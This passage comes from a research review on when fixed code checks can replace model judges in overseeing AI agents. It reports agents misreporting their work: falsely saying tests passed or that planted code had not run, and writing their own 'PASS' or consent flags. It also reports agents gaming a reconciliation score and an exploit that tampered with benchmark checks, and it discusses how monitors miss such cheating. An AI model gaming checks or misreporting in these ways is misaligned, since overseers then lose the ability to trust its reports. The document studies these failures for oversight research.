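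However, the new agreement was often wrong. The longer instructions produced a unanimous label for 71 regulatory predicates on which the models had previously disagreed, and that label was correct for 41 of them, or 57.7%. The majority vote under the original instructions had been correct for 49.3% of the same predicates, but labelling all 71 decidable would have been correct for 74.6%. Rhodes then replaced the eight examples in the instructions with eight others that were equally correct. This time accuracy on the newly unanimous predicates was 75.9%, and the set of predicates was partly different. Two careful authors could therefore write sound instructions and get quite different results.

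Of the 30 errors under the first set of examples, 29 were under-claims. A bank mainly worried about missed violations might accept these errors, since the downside is extra calls to a judge. But the longer instructions did not reduce the disputed share of the credit agent's rules, which stayed at 33%.

Rhodes also tested the checks. For each predicate from the EU AI Act, the system wrote a check and compared the check's verdicts with those of a reference judge, another language model, on cases not used to write the check. At the strictest setting, the system accepted a check only if it matched the judge on every case.

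This setting accepted 43 of 173 predicates, and 34 of those 43 (79.1%) were decidable. Much of that apparent success came from 16 predicates on which the judge had given the same verdict in every case. All 16 were decidable, but a check can match a constant verdict by always returning that verdict. Of the other 27 accepted predicates, 18 (66.7%) were decidable, barely above the 62.2% among all predicates with varying verdicts.

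The method failed because it measured whether code could reproduce the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge treats any mention of a conflict as adequate disclosure. A check that searches for the word "conflict" will match the judge's verdicts perfectly, even though deciding whether a disclosure is adequate still requires judgment. Requiring more agreement would only select checks that copied the judge more closely, including its mistakes.

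### COVER: testing the check instead of trusting the label

Rhodes's alternative is COVER, short for "corroborate-then-verify". In the first step, nomination, the four models label every predicate. A unanimous "decidable" label puts a predicate at the front of the queue for testing but does not approve it. In the published algorithm, predicates without a unanimous label can still be tested afterwards if the budget allows.

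The system then generates a check, which consists of named facts to read from the record, called slots, and a rule that combines them. For the disclosure deadline, the slots might hold the dates when the firm learned of the conflict and when it disclosed it. A model fills the slots and code applies the rule, much as in FormalJudge. The check must then pass four gates.

| Gate | Requirement | Invented example of a check that fails |
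|---|---|---|
| Structure | The check does more than repeat the value of one slot | "Pass if the disclosure is adequate", where a model fills in "adequate" |
| Groundedness | Enough of the slots come from attested fields | A check that reads a flag set by the agent |
| Sensitivity | Changing a slot's value changes the verdict on at least one record | A check that passes everything |
| Invariance | The verdict stays the same when a fixed procedure rewords the record | A check whose verdict changes when a neutral introduction precedes the record |

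If the check passes, it replaces the judge for that predicate. If it fails, the predicate goes to a judge permanently. COVER also sends a predicate to the judge when its check crashes or lacks a field it needs.

The groundedness gate depends on attested fields, which the agent can't alter. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set customer_consent_logged to "True" without explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so a check that only read the field would pass an agent that set it to "True" without ever asking for consent. COVER therefore rejects this rule's predicate, however confidently the models classify it as decidable.

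The firm could make explicit consent easier to check by changing how it records consent. If customers consented by pressing a button on a form, and the form's server wrote the entry, code could confirm that the entry existed before the agent acted. The entry would not show that the customer understood the form. If customers consented in conversation, an attested transcript would establish what they said, but someone would still have to judge whether it amounted to explicit consent.

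Rhodes applied COVER to the credit agent's 73 predicates, using 36 synthetic records of agent sessions. The strictest version admitted 20 predicates, which would remove 27.4% of judge calls. Seventeen of the 20 were decidable, a precision of 85.0%. Unanimity alone had a precision of 82.9% and removed 56.2% of the calls. COVER rejected five of the seven over-claims that passed unanimity, but admitted one that unanimity excluded.

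Rhodes acknowledges that these results are modest. COVER did not meet the study's target, which was to beat unanimity's precision while removing a similar share of calls. The sample is also too small to show that the gates do better than selecting predicates at random. About 67% of the 73 predicates were decidable, which falls within the 95% confidence interval around 17 out of 20 (roughly 64% to 95%).

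The design also has a gap, because a model still fills the slots in a check even though COVER consults no model about whether to admit it. One check consisted only of "not agent_gave_restructuring_advice". The structure gate is meant to catch checks that leave the whole question to a model, but it apparently missed this one, perhaps because of the "not". The model filling that slot has to decide what counts as restructuring advice, so the result is model-generated advice even though code returns the verdict. Rhodes tried to detect such slots by having the model fill each one five times. The model's readings were perfectly consistent for nine of 13 decidable predicates and five of seven judgment predicates, so consistency did not separate the two kinds.

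A check can also pass all four gates while testing only part of its predicate. One of the agent's obligations contained three requirements, and the check for that obligation tested only one.

Small error rates in sorting add up when a rule has many predicates. If a system sorts each of ten predicates correctly with independent probability 0.95, the chance that it sorts all ten correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To reach 95% for the whole rule, it would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each predicate. This calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because a judge may still give the right verdict on an under-claimed predicate. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a model that misreads one field name as mechanical will probably misread similar ones. Such shared errors would leave more rules entirely correct but concentrate the mistakes in the others.

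### Are the rules simply ambiguous?

Rhodes argues that vague rules, which people might also disagree about, don't explain these results, because genuine ambiguity should make the models hesitate, and they instead gave confident, opposite answers. The models also contradicted themselves when a fixed template reworded predicates without changing their meaning. Opus changed its label for 33% of disputed predicates and 5% of undisputed ones, and GPT-4o did so for 44% and 7%. Sonnet showed little difference between the two groups, and Llama changed its label more often on undisputed predicates.

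This reply is only partly convincing. The instructions forbade hedging, so the lack of hesitation is weak evidence. A slight change of wording would also be most likely to change a label in borderline cases, whether the model or the rule was at fault. Rhodes concedes that some predicates have no correct classification and argues that a single model's confident label is worthless for those as well. That argument is sound, so the case against letting one model classify the predicates doesn't depend on how much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity.

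Some criteria seem ambiguous only because information is missing. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), three co-authors judged 75 items against criteria from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and an SEC regulation, marking each criterion as met, not met or not applicable. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.49 to 0.60. When they judged 35 of the disputed items again after being given the legal conditions that trigger each obligation, kappa rose to between 0.73 and 0.91.

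The same people were judging the same items a second time, and agreement does not prove that they were right. They were also judging particular cases, whereas Rhodes's models were classifying the predicates themselves. Still, the result suggests that before calling a rule vague, a firm can write down when the rule applies and treat that condition as a separate predicate.

### Letting people fix the split in advance

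Rhodes says sorting must be repeated for every predicate on every action, far too often for people to do it. But Rhodes also holds that decidability is a property of the criterion, not the case. If so, a person can sort each predicate once and the system can store the answer. At five minutes each, the credit agent's 73 predicates would take about six hours, and 5,000 predicates would take about ten working weeks. That is a lot of work, but a regulated firm could manage it, and it would need repeating only when a rule or the format of the records changed. Rhodes's conclusion also calls for settling the boundary in advance.

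Benchmark designers already work this way. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) recommends using a parser to check the syntax of diagrams that a model draws from a description, and a judge to check their logic. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, lists 53 hard rules in its grading configuration for code to check. If a designer mistakenly lists a rule that the grader doesn't support, the grader reports an error instead of recording a violation by the agent.

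People can also limit what a model may send to code. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system in which people prepare a closed list of 34 conditions that code can evaluate, and a model matches sentences in a company's policy to items on the list. The system takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims, an approach similar to attested fields. Among calls that changed data, the resulting rules cut the violation rate from 66.3% to 2.6% in tests with an airline policy and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a retail test. These figures cover only the policy clauses that the researchers had encoded for scoring.

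The model's matching still needed checking. Automatic tests found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer. One candidate required authentication before any action, including the lookups that perform authentication, so no customer could have authenticated. A closed list stops a model from inventing a check for "material", but the model can still misapply the listed conditions.

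Rules that fixed checks can't settle still need an evaluator. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that the parties to a legal instrument name the evaluator of such clauses in advance, whether a person, a specified model or a mixture, and state how much weight its findings carry. Each finding is recorded with the evaluator's version and a digest of what it evaluated. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant that handles these rules automatically. A model translates the policy into executable obligations, such as closing any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on. If the system can't validate an obligation's details, it drops the obligation and the rule becomes advisory. This is a sensible default, but the validation tests whether the resulting command is valid, and a valid command can still depend on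 a condition that needed judgment.

Rules are hardest to sort in advance when they depend on their setting. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,361 policies in the instruction files that 64 software projects provide for coding agents. They classified 83% as observable by a computer system, but only 26.4% of those were self-contained, so about 22% of all the policies could become checks as written. Another 64.2% of the observable policies needed knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and a person could supply that once per project. The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change.

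The 83% figure probably overestimates what code can settle. Zheng and colleagues classify "update docs when behavior changes" as an observable policy. Code can detect whether the documentation changed, but deciding whether a program's behaviour has changed in a way users need to know about often takes judgment. Language models assigned the labels, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements.

People also over-claim what fixed checks can settle. IFEval's designers chose instructions that code could verify. Zhou and Shbita tested the benchmark with a program that produced a fixed string such as "AAA" whatever the instruction. It scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. The checks correctly passed the program on the formatting constraints it satisfied, but it would be a mistake to read the total as a measure of how well a system follows instructions.

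Trying to write the check can expose such mistakes early. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends validating a translated policy before using it, and notes that a failure may come from the translation or from ambiguity in the original. A firm could have two people independently write checks for the same predicate and run both on old records. If the verdicts differ, the firm can clarify the rule or send the predicate to a judge. Matching verdicts may still reflect a mistake that both people made, so someone should also compare the checks with cases that people have judged in full.

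## How reliable are fixed checks compared with model judges?

Fixed checks made fewer mistakes than model judges in most published comparisons. But those comparisons mainly covered questions that code could answer, and in some cases researchers had first found and repaired faults in the checks. An audit of the official checks for several AI benchmarks found faults in at least a third of the tasks on three of them.

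### Comparisons with human verdicts

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with code that inspects the result of each task. People, the fixed checks and a model judge scored 120 completed tasks, and the checks and the judge used the same checklist. The checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on single checklist items, where agreement with people was 97.3% for the checks and 92.2% for the judge, but a task has about seven items on average, and one wrong item can change the task's verdict.

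The two methods used different evidence. The fixed checks read the application's own data, such as the contents of a saved spreadsheet. The judge read the agent's log of reasoning and actions, picked out the steps that seemed to matter and looked at screenshots of them. In one case, an agent typed two words into a single spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, an error that is obvious in the file but hard to see in a screenshot. So the comparison partly reflects what evidence each method had, and a judge that could query the file might have narrowed the gap.

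The checks had also been repaired, which raised their agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge agreed with people 79.2% of the time, so more than half of the checks' final lead came from the repairs. Wei and colleagues used a model judge to help find the faults, running 450 simple tasks and comparing each check's verdict with the model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the check was at fault in 76 of them. An automated procedure repaired 68 of those 76.

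Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that needed visual judgment, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes, so the result applies to work with outcomes that code can inspect.

A model judge did much worse in *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which trained AI auditors to pose as customers and provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking its policies. Code scored compliance with 16 of the 20 policies. The judge, with some supporting evidence from code, initially scored the other four, including a rule that the agent must get explicit confirmation before changing a booking.

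Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases under those four policies and disagreed on only one. The judge matched their shared verdict on 82 of the other 207 (39.6%), with 121 false alarms and four misses. The researchers found violations in only 42 of those cases, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have matched them 79.7% of the time. In an earlier test, more than 90% of the judge's repeated labels had matched, so its consistency was a poor guide to its accuracy.

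The researchers then replaced the judge with code for all four policies. For the confirmation rule, the code checks for a tool call that changes a booking without prior confirmation. During one auditor's training, the number of violations of this rule that the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but the code confirmed none of them. The agent rarely held or made a booking, so it had few chances to break the rule. The auditor had apparently learned to produce conversations that set off false alarms.

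This is strong evidence against that particular judge but weaker evidence for the code that replaced it, because the human labels measured only the judge's accuracy. For the other three policies, the code mostly matches patterns in the agent's replies, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations that depend on meaning. The switch also made little difference to the main result. The best auditors exposed 12 of the 20 policies under the original scoring and 11 under the new one, and no auditor changed rank.

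### Arithmetic

Code has its clearest advantage in calculation. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, asked two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, for orders that a broker could carry out. Fixed checks then tested each recommendation against the portfolio's limits and the broker's fees. The broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 of an order, or part of it:

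fee = ⌈order ÷ $1,000⌉ × $2.50

The brackets mean "round up". The fee for one $900 order is $2.50, but the fees for two $450 orders total $5.00. Another rule requires orders of at least $250, because the fee would exceed 1% of a smaller order.

Each model worked through 24 difficult scenarios three times under each of three prompts. The table gives the share of runs that broke no rule.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
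|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Rules stated in prose | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Fee arithmetic already worked out | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the failures were mainly of computation, not judgment. That fits GPT-5.5's results under the first prompt, where its violations were 29 needless splits and 18 orders below the minimum. Opus 4.8 mostly failed by giving no dollar amounts, which happened in 30 of its 72 runs. Supplying the arithmetic fixed this too, so the lack of it may have been the cause, but omitting an amount is different from miscalculating it. The scenarios' lists of facts never stated the fee, which might excuse some failures under the first prompt but would not explain why stating the rules helped so little.

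These models were giving advice rather than judging it, so the result is only indirect evidence about model judges. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested the model judge that scores all 500 tasks of the MCP-Atlas benchmark. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off. On 100 tasks, the judge wrongly failed answers that were 4% off, and on 40 it wrongly passed answers that were 6% off. Once the two numbers are known, code can check whether an answer is within the limit with a subtraction and a comparison.

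Ordinary code can get arithmetic wrong as well. Barbieri and colleagues' own planning program used to make the same needless splits for cash amounts between $625 and $1,000. They found the fault by running the program over a range of amounts, corrected the rule, and added a test that compares the program's fee with the lowest possible fee.

### A stronger judge

Tests can also help when nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that language models write to simulate processes such as handling loan applications. Users can ask these programs what would have happened under different conditions. Some programs reproduced the recorded history perfectly but still got such questions wrong. In one set of records, every applicant took exactly one day to complete a form, and one program assumed this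 was true for everyone. When asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, it gave an answer that was a day late.

Vouch tests a program by making small changes and checking that the program responds as the rules require. For example, if one applicant's form takes an hour longer, that applicant's results should change, but nothing earlier should. A model first translates the user's question into a structured request, but Vouch uses fixed tests to decide whether to release the answer. Of 277 wrong answers from programs written by Claude models, checking against history let 207 through, while Vouch let through five. But Vouch also withheld 430 of 6,075 correct answers.

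The researchers compared Vouch with judges based on two Claude models, Haiku and the stronger Sonnet. A judge can look safer by accepting fewer answers, so the table compares each judge with Vouch when both accept the same number.

| Judge | Answers in the comparison | Errors among those the judge accepted | Errors among those Vouch accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, assessing each answer | 2,028 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
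| Haiku, assessing the whole program | 6,352 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Haiku, able to run the program | 679 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Sonnet, assessing each answer | 101 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When Sonnet set its own threshold, it accepted 94.1% of the 101 answers and Vouch accepted 84.2%, with no errors in either group. Sonnet was more useful on this sample, but the sample contained at most four wrong answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Even if the answers were independent, about 95 acceptances without an error could occur with a true error rate of around 3%. This does not show that Sonnet is better than the tests, but it is a good reason not to assume that the findings about Haiku apply to stronger judges.

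Model judges often didn't run the program even when they could. Haiku ran it for 41.8% of the answers and Sonnet for 11 of 50, and they decided the rest by reading. A fixed test may have an advantage partly because it always runs.

Vouch was least useful when the rules changed. After the researchers added one worker to a team, every program failed to reproduce the new records, so Vouch accepted nothing. This was safe, since 47.1% of the programs' answers were wrong, but a simpler method did better. It accepted an answer only if Haiku produced the same one from the rules and records, without the program. It accepted answers to 47.4% of the questions, and none were wrong.

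### Official checks that pass wrong answers

Benchmark designers write fixed checks to decide whether an agent has completed a task, and other researchers usually treat the verdicts as correct. Zhang and colleagues audited the official checks of six benchmarks. For one of them, Agents' Last Exam, they examined 82 tasks, each with its own evaluation program, in four steps:

1. A model reads the program and finds the boundaries between passing and failing. For each boundary it writes a wrong answer that should fail and a right one that should pass, and it reports any suspected faults.
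2. The system confirms that the code cited in each report exists.
3. A second model sees only the report and the code, and tries to refute the report. Any doubt counts as a refutation.
4. The researchers run the example through the real evaluation program, after confirming that the official solution gets full marks.

The first model reported 723 faults, of which 158 survived the attempt at refutation. Zhang and colleagues ran examples for 70 of these and confirmed 36, in 27 of the 82 tasks. Two examples contradicted the report, 31 were inconclusive because the official solution did not get full marks in the researchers' environment, and one failed to run. If the unconfirmed surviving reports are also right, 62 tasks are faulty rather than 27. As a control, the researchers gave the first model one correct program and one with a planted fault. It found the planted fault and reported none in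 the correct program.

Models proposed the faults and execution confirmed them, which is a sensible way to combine the two. But execution can only establish what score the evaluation program gives an example. Judging whether the example deserved that score depends on how the models read the task. Often there is little doubt about that judgment. One program was meant to assess an analysis of patients' survival but only searched the submitted script for five text patterns, and passed a script that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. Another compared five totals and gave full marks even when every transaction belonged to an "unknown customer".

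The other benchmarks had faults too.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong answer or reject a right one |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 give full marks to the official solution with one block of changes removed |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 accept an answer that just misses; on 24 more, the database comparison passes an agent that does nothing |
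| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66 | 6 accept a damaged output |
| MCP-Atlas (scored by a model judge) | 500 | 72 change verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |

The rates show that an official fixed check can miss plain errors. But the researchers used different kinds of examples for each benchmark, so the rates aren't comparable and don't show that MCP-Atlas's judge is more reliable than the fixed checks.

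Among the 158 surviving reports from Agents' Last Exam, 91 described checking programs that were too lenient and 29 described ones that were too strict. Checks that models write, however, tend to be too strict. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas to generate checks automatically, and on Terminal-Bench its checks accepted only 45% of the official solutions. In a customer-service task, a check generated by another system rejected a correct flight booking because it included a free bag. The model that wrote the check had assumed that a basic ticket never comes with a free bag, but the customer's silver membership included one.

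### When a recorded PASS is only a claim

A check can apply a sound rule to a statement that nobody has verified. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, studied a live platform where AI agents work together. A coordinating account announces repairs to the platform's code and marks them as passed. Code that reads these announcements can confirm that the account wrote "PASS", but not whether a test ran. Lei and Lei searched the code for the repairs described in all ten announcements of a change to a specific file.

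Lei and Lei could not confirm four of the ten repairs in the files named, but the individual cases seem less alarming than that figure. In two cases, the expected code was in a different file, so either the repair or the announcement had the wrong location. In the third, the code was in a file with the right name, but in a directory the re-check had not searched. In the fourth, it was in the named file, and Lei and Lei trace the failure to a rule they had not documented.

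They also report that three of the ten files had not changed since the announcement. This test is badly designed because a repair normally comes before its announcement, so a file could easily have no later changes even if the announcement was honest.

The study therefore doesn't show that any of the ten repairs was missing. It also doesn't show that they worked, because the researchers inspected the code without running it. One of the researchers also operates the account that made the announcements. The re-check produced failures of its own that needed checking, which supports the point in the paper's title.

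A "PASS" entry is much better evidence if a test runner wrote it to an attested field and the agent cannot interfere with the test runner. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the official checks ran in an environment that the agent or its code could modify.

A fixed check can have a similar weakness in its rule. In a banking task, one generated check tested whether the agent had verified the customer's identity. It accepted either a database record of the verification or a conversation in which the customer gave a date of birth, so it passed a session that had the conversation but no record. Veritas instructs the model writing a check to rely on the database whenever it can, because an agent can easily write that it has done something when it hasn't.

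### Valid form and correct content

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew. In the first version, a model read the whole log and wrote the whole summary in JSON, a standard data format. Every summary was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which required certain sections to be present and filled in. A crew could have seen no pending tasks in a summary because the model had dropped them.

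The engineers then checked which fields already had values in the log. More than half did, including times and severity levels, and code now copies those. The model fills in only the fields that need interpretation, such as which section a record belongs in. If it returns a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and logs the conflict. On 15 synthetic logs, the share of summaries that met the contract rose to 47%, then 73%, then 100%.

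A summary can meet the contract and still be wrong, because the check only tests whether the sections have content. The later gains came from filling empty sections with a note that listed what the system had examined and stated that it had found nothing. For a quiet shift, this is better than a blank. But if the model overlooks a repair that the next crew needs to finish, code may write that there was nothing to follow up, and the summary will pass. The note should therefore make clear to the crew that a model did the review. Fields copied from the log can also be wrong, because they reproduce the operator's errors, such as an incorrect severity.

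### Four kinds of fault

These failures fall into four groups, which call for different repairs.

| Fault | Example | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong rule:** the check tests for something other than the requirement | The check that rejected a free bag; FormalJudge's formula, which accepted a hotel stay that began too late | The same wrong verdict returns every time, and an example with a known answer exposes it |
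| **Incomplete rule:** the check tests only part of the requirement | The program that compared five totals and ignored the customers | Work passes and then fails in use, or passes after someone removes a necessary part |
| **Untrusted data:** the agent could have written or altered the evidence | A "PASS" that the agent wrote itself | A clean rerun, or a record that the agent cannot alter, gives a different answer |
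| **Stale data:** the evidence, or the check's assumption about where to find it, is out of date | A test result from before the agent's last edit | The result is older than the work, or errors begin after a software update |

A fixed check can fail correct work if it relies on outdated assumptions about the software. In one OpenComputer task, an agent had to tag and rate three photographs in the program darktable. The check marked four of the ten items as failed because it searched for the tags in a database file where darktable no longer stored them. The search produced an error, which the check counted as a failure by the agent. A model judge correctly passed all ten items. If the check had reported the four items as unresolved, the reviewer would have known to look at the check first.

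People tend to find overly strict checks because someone whose work was rejected complains. Nobody complains about a wrong answer that passes, so people have to look for overly lenient checks deliberately. In the invented coding case, the company could remove the agent's bug fix and rerun the 214 tests. If the results stayed the same, the tests would not be checking the fix.

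## What happens when a model interprets the computed facts?

Reviewers often see a test result alongside a verdict from a model judge, which has read the result and the rest of the session record. The verdict is advice even if every fact behind it is computed. In the invented coding case, the judge might read that 212 of 214 tests passed and conclude that the two failures are unrelated to the bug fix.

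A model can conclude more than a computed fact supports. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent used a mock client in place of the real program to test whether a plugin would start. The test completed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The result was correct for the mock client, but the test had not covered the user's situation.

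A judge may also rely on an incorrect tool result. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to know which results are correct, and the easiest way is to insert the incorrect ones deliberately.

### True and false notes about the same code

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models whether C or C++ functions contained a security vulnerability. They used 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version. They varied only the notes that the models received from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation, such as reading from an array, the notes listed the conditions that the code guarantees and the protections that it lacks.

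| Condition | What the model received with the code |
|---|---|
| No notes | Nothing |
| All true notes | Everything the analyser reported |
| Relevant true notes | Notes about operations that the repair affected |
| Irrelevant true notes | Warnings about other operations |
| False assurance | For a vulnerable function, a note that the missing check exists |
| False alarm | For a repaired function, a note that the added check is missing |

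The study covered eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits, although most configurations received only some of the conditions. The models could refute every false assurance by reading the function. For example, according to one note, line 12 checked whether a number was negative, but that line contained only "return -1".

Showing the model all of the true notes raised accuracy by only 0.02 in each of the two configurations that Liu and Gao tested this way, and both confidence intervals included zero. Limiting the notes to relevant operations raised accuracy by 0.06 and 0.04, but these gains were not significant either. These results may not apply to other computed facts, because the analyser used only the function, which the model could also read, whereas a test result comes from running the program and can give a judge new information.

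False assurances did more damage. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. It missed ten functions that it had caught with true notes and caught one that it had missed. Four of seven models tested later also detected significantly fewer vulnerabilities, with losses of 13 to 19 percentage points.

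False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration, and deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions rose from 67% to 79%. The model typically went to the operation named in the note, found the supposedly missing check, and cleared the function. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. Liu and Gao suggest that the model has something to look for after a warning but a reason to stop looking after an assurance. This resembles automation bias in people.

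Liu and Gao tested whether false assurances are harder to refute by asking deepseek-chat only to check the notes, without judging the function. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually find the error when it looked. False assurances were still somewhat harder to refute. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 48 repaired functions but only 36 vulnerable ones. Proving that a check is missing can require reading the whole function, whereas one line of code can prove that it exists.

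Two features of the experiment may have increased the effect. The prompt told the models that the analysis "is exact for this function's code", so a model that relied on an assurance was partly following its instructions. For vulnerable functions, the false assurance also replaced a true warning about the missing protection, so the 11-point loss combines the effects of removing the warning and adding the assurance.

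The most dangerous computed result for an oversight system is a wrong one that reports no problem. If the file comparison in the coding case looks in the wrong folder and reports that no test file has changed, the judge will probably not open the test files. If the comparison wrongly reports a change, the judge is more likely to look at the file and discover the mistake.

### Measuring deference separately from suspicion

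Accuracy can hide how much a model defers to its notes. A model that calls almost every function vulnerable will lose little accuracy to false assurances, and false alarms can't make it much more suspicious. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards the notes' own claims:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

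asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The first line applies to vulnerable functions and the second to repaired ones. Suppose a model labels 20 of 100 vulnerable functions safe when given true notes and 31 when given false assurances. The assurance shift is +0.11. If it labels 40 of 100 repaired functions vulnerable with true notes and 34 with false alarms, the alarm shift is −0.06, and the asymmetry is 0.17. If both kinds of false note shifted the model's answers equally, the asymmetry would be zero.

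Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction before testing seven more models. The average asymmetry in the new models was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24), and six of the seven had a positive asymmetry. The exception, Kimi K2.6, labeled most functions vulnerable whatever the notes contained. The measure reduces the influence of this kind of tendency but can't remove it, because a model that already labels nearly everything vulnerable can't shift much further toward that answer.

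### Getting the judge to check its evidence

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the same notes. Rewording each assurance as something "to verify" initially raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. In a repeat test on new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. Printing the cited line of code beside each note didn't change detection under false assurances, even when the line plainly contradicted the note. Removing all assurances didn't help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

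A separate checking step worked better. In one call, a model compared each note with the code and marked it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the next, the auditor received the notes that survived this check and a list of the refuted ones. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing its accuracy under true notes. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but the gain was not significant.

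The 12-point gain probably overstates how much deference the checking step removed. On these pairs, false assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's detection by only about six points compared with true notes, so the step raised detection above its level with true notes. One likely reason is that every false assurance concerned an operation affected by the repair, so telling the auditor that the code contradicted the assurance also pointed it towards the vulnerability. In ordinary use, a false assurance might concern a harmless operation, and refuting it would reveal much less.

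The checking step also produces advice, because a model does the checking. When deepseek-chat checked the notes on their own, it wrongly refuted 45% of the true warnings. Code could settle some of these questions, such as whether a cited line contains a comparison.

### The agent's report and the session record

In Liu and Gao's experiment, the judge had the code. A monitor that receives only an agent's report lacks that evidence, and reports often omit important facts. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied agents that loaded a planted file in place of a genuine software library. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents noted a risk somewhere in the record of 46 trials, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. In three of those 13, the agent wrote that the planted code had not run, although independent audits showed that it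 had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

A report can also change before anyone reads it. In five of 40 runs described in *Truthgate* (2026), the agent wrote in its report that its tests had passed when it had not yet run them. The tests then failed, and all five agents corrected their reports. The record of commands preserved the false claims, but a judge that read only the finished files would have found five honest reports.

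In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) studied whether monitors can distinguish cheating from honest failure. An agent had to reconcile orders with delivery records, and it saw a score equal to the share of listed orders it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without evidence. An honest agent could also score too high if it recorded wrong quantities and then marked every order complete.

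In scripted runs, an honest agent and a cheating agent both scored 100% with only half the orders correct. The honest agent's report overstated its accuracy, while the cheating agent, which had removed orders, gave a report that was literally true. A monitor reading only the reports would have more reason to suspect the honest agent, but the session record shows which agent removed the orders.

Kezendirane designed three views for the monitors: the task and report alone, the same with the full record, and the full record with a computed list of state changes. The list showed, for instance, whether a removed order had been part of the original task. The published comparisons focus on the second and third views, and adding the computed facts did not reliably help. The table covers 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures.

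| Monitor | Cheating caught, full record | Cheating caught, with computed changes | Honest failures flagged, full record | Honest failures flagged, with computed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt naming two cheats | 10 | 13 | 10 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, same prompt | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt defining cheating by its effect | 11 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The smaller model caught more cheating but doubled its false alarms, and the stronger model caught less cheating. Fourteen attempts are too few to establish the size of these changes. But Gemini still missed several cases even though the computed list nearly gave the monitors the answer.

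A fixed check with two rules caught all 14 attempts and also flagged one honest failure. This is unsurprising because the rules closely matched the conditions Kezendirane had used to label the attempts. Still, the result shows that once someone can describe a trick precisely, asking a model to interpret the relevant facts may only add errors.

The rules didn't help with an unfamiliar trick, in which the agent raised its percentage by adding and completing extra orders. Neither the fixed check nor Gemini flagged any of 25 such runs. Gemini mentioned the extra work in 82 of 100 explanations but didn't treat it as cheating. With the full record, Llama flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 honest ones, but all its explanations stated incorrectly that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who compared such an explanation with the record would find it false and might dismiss a correct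 alarm. When Llama also received the computed state changes, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs.

So finding evidence and understanding it seem to be different abilities. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) also found that monitors could retrieve better evidence about an agent's decision but interpret the decision less well.

### When an account of careful work backfires

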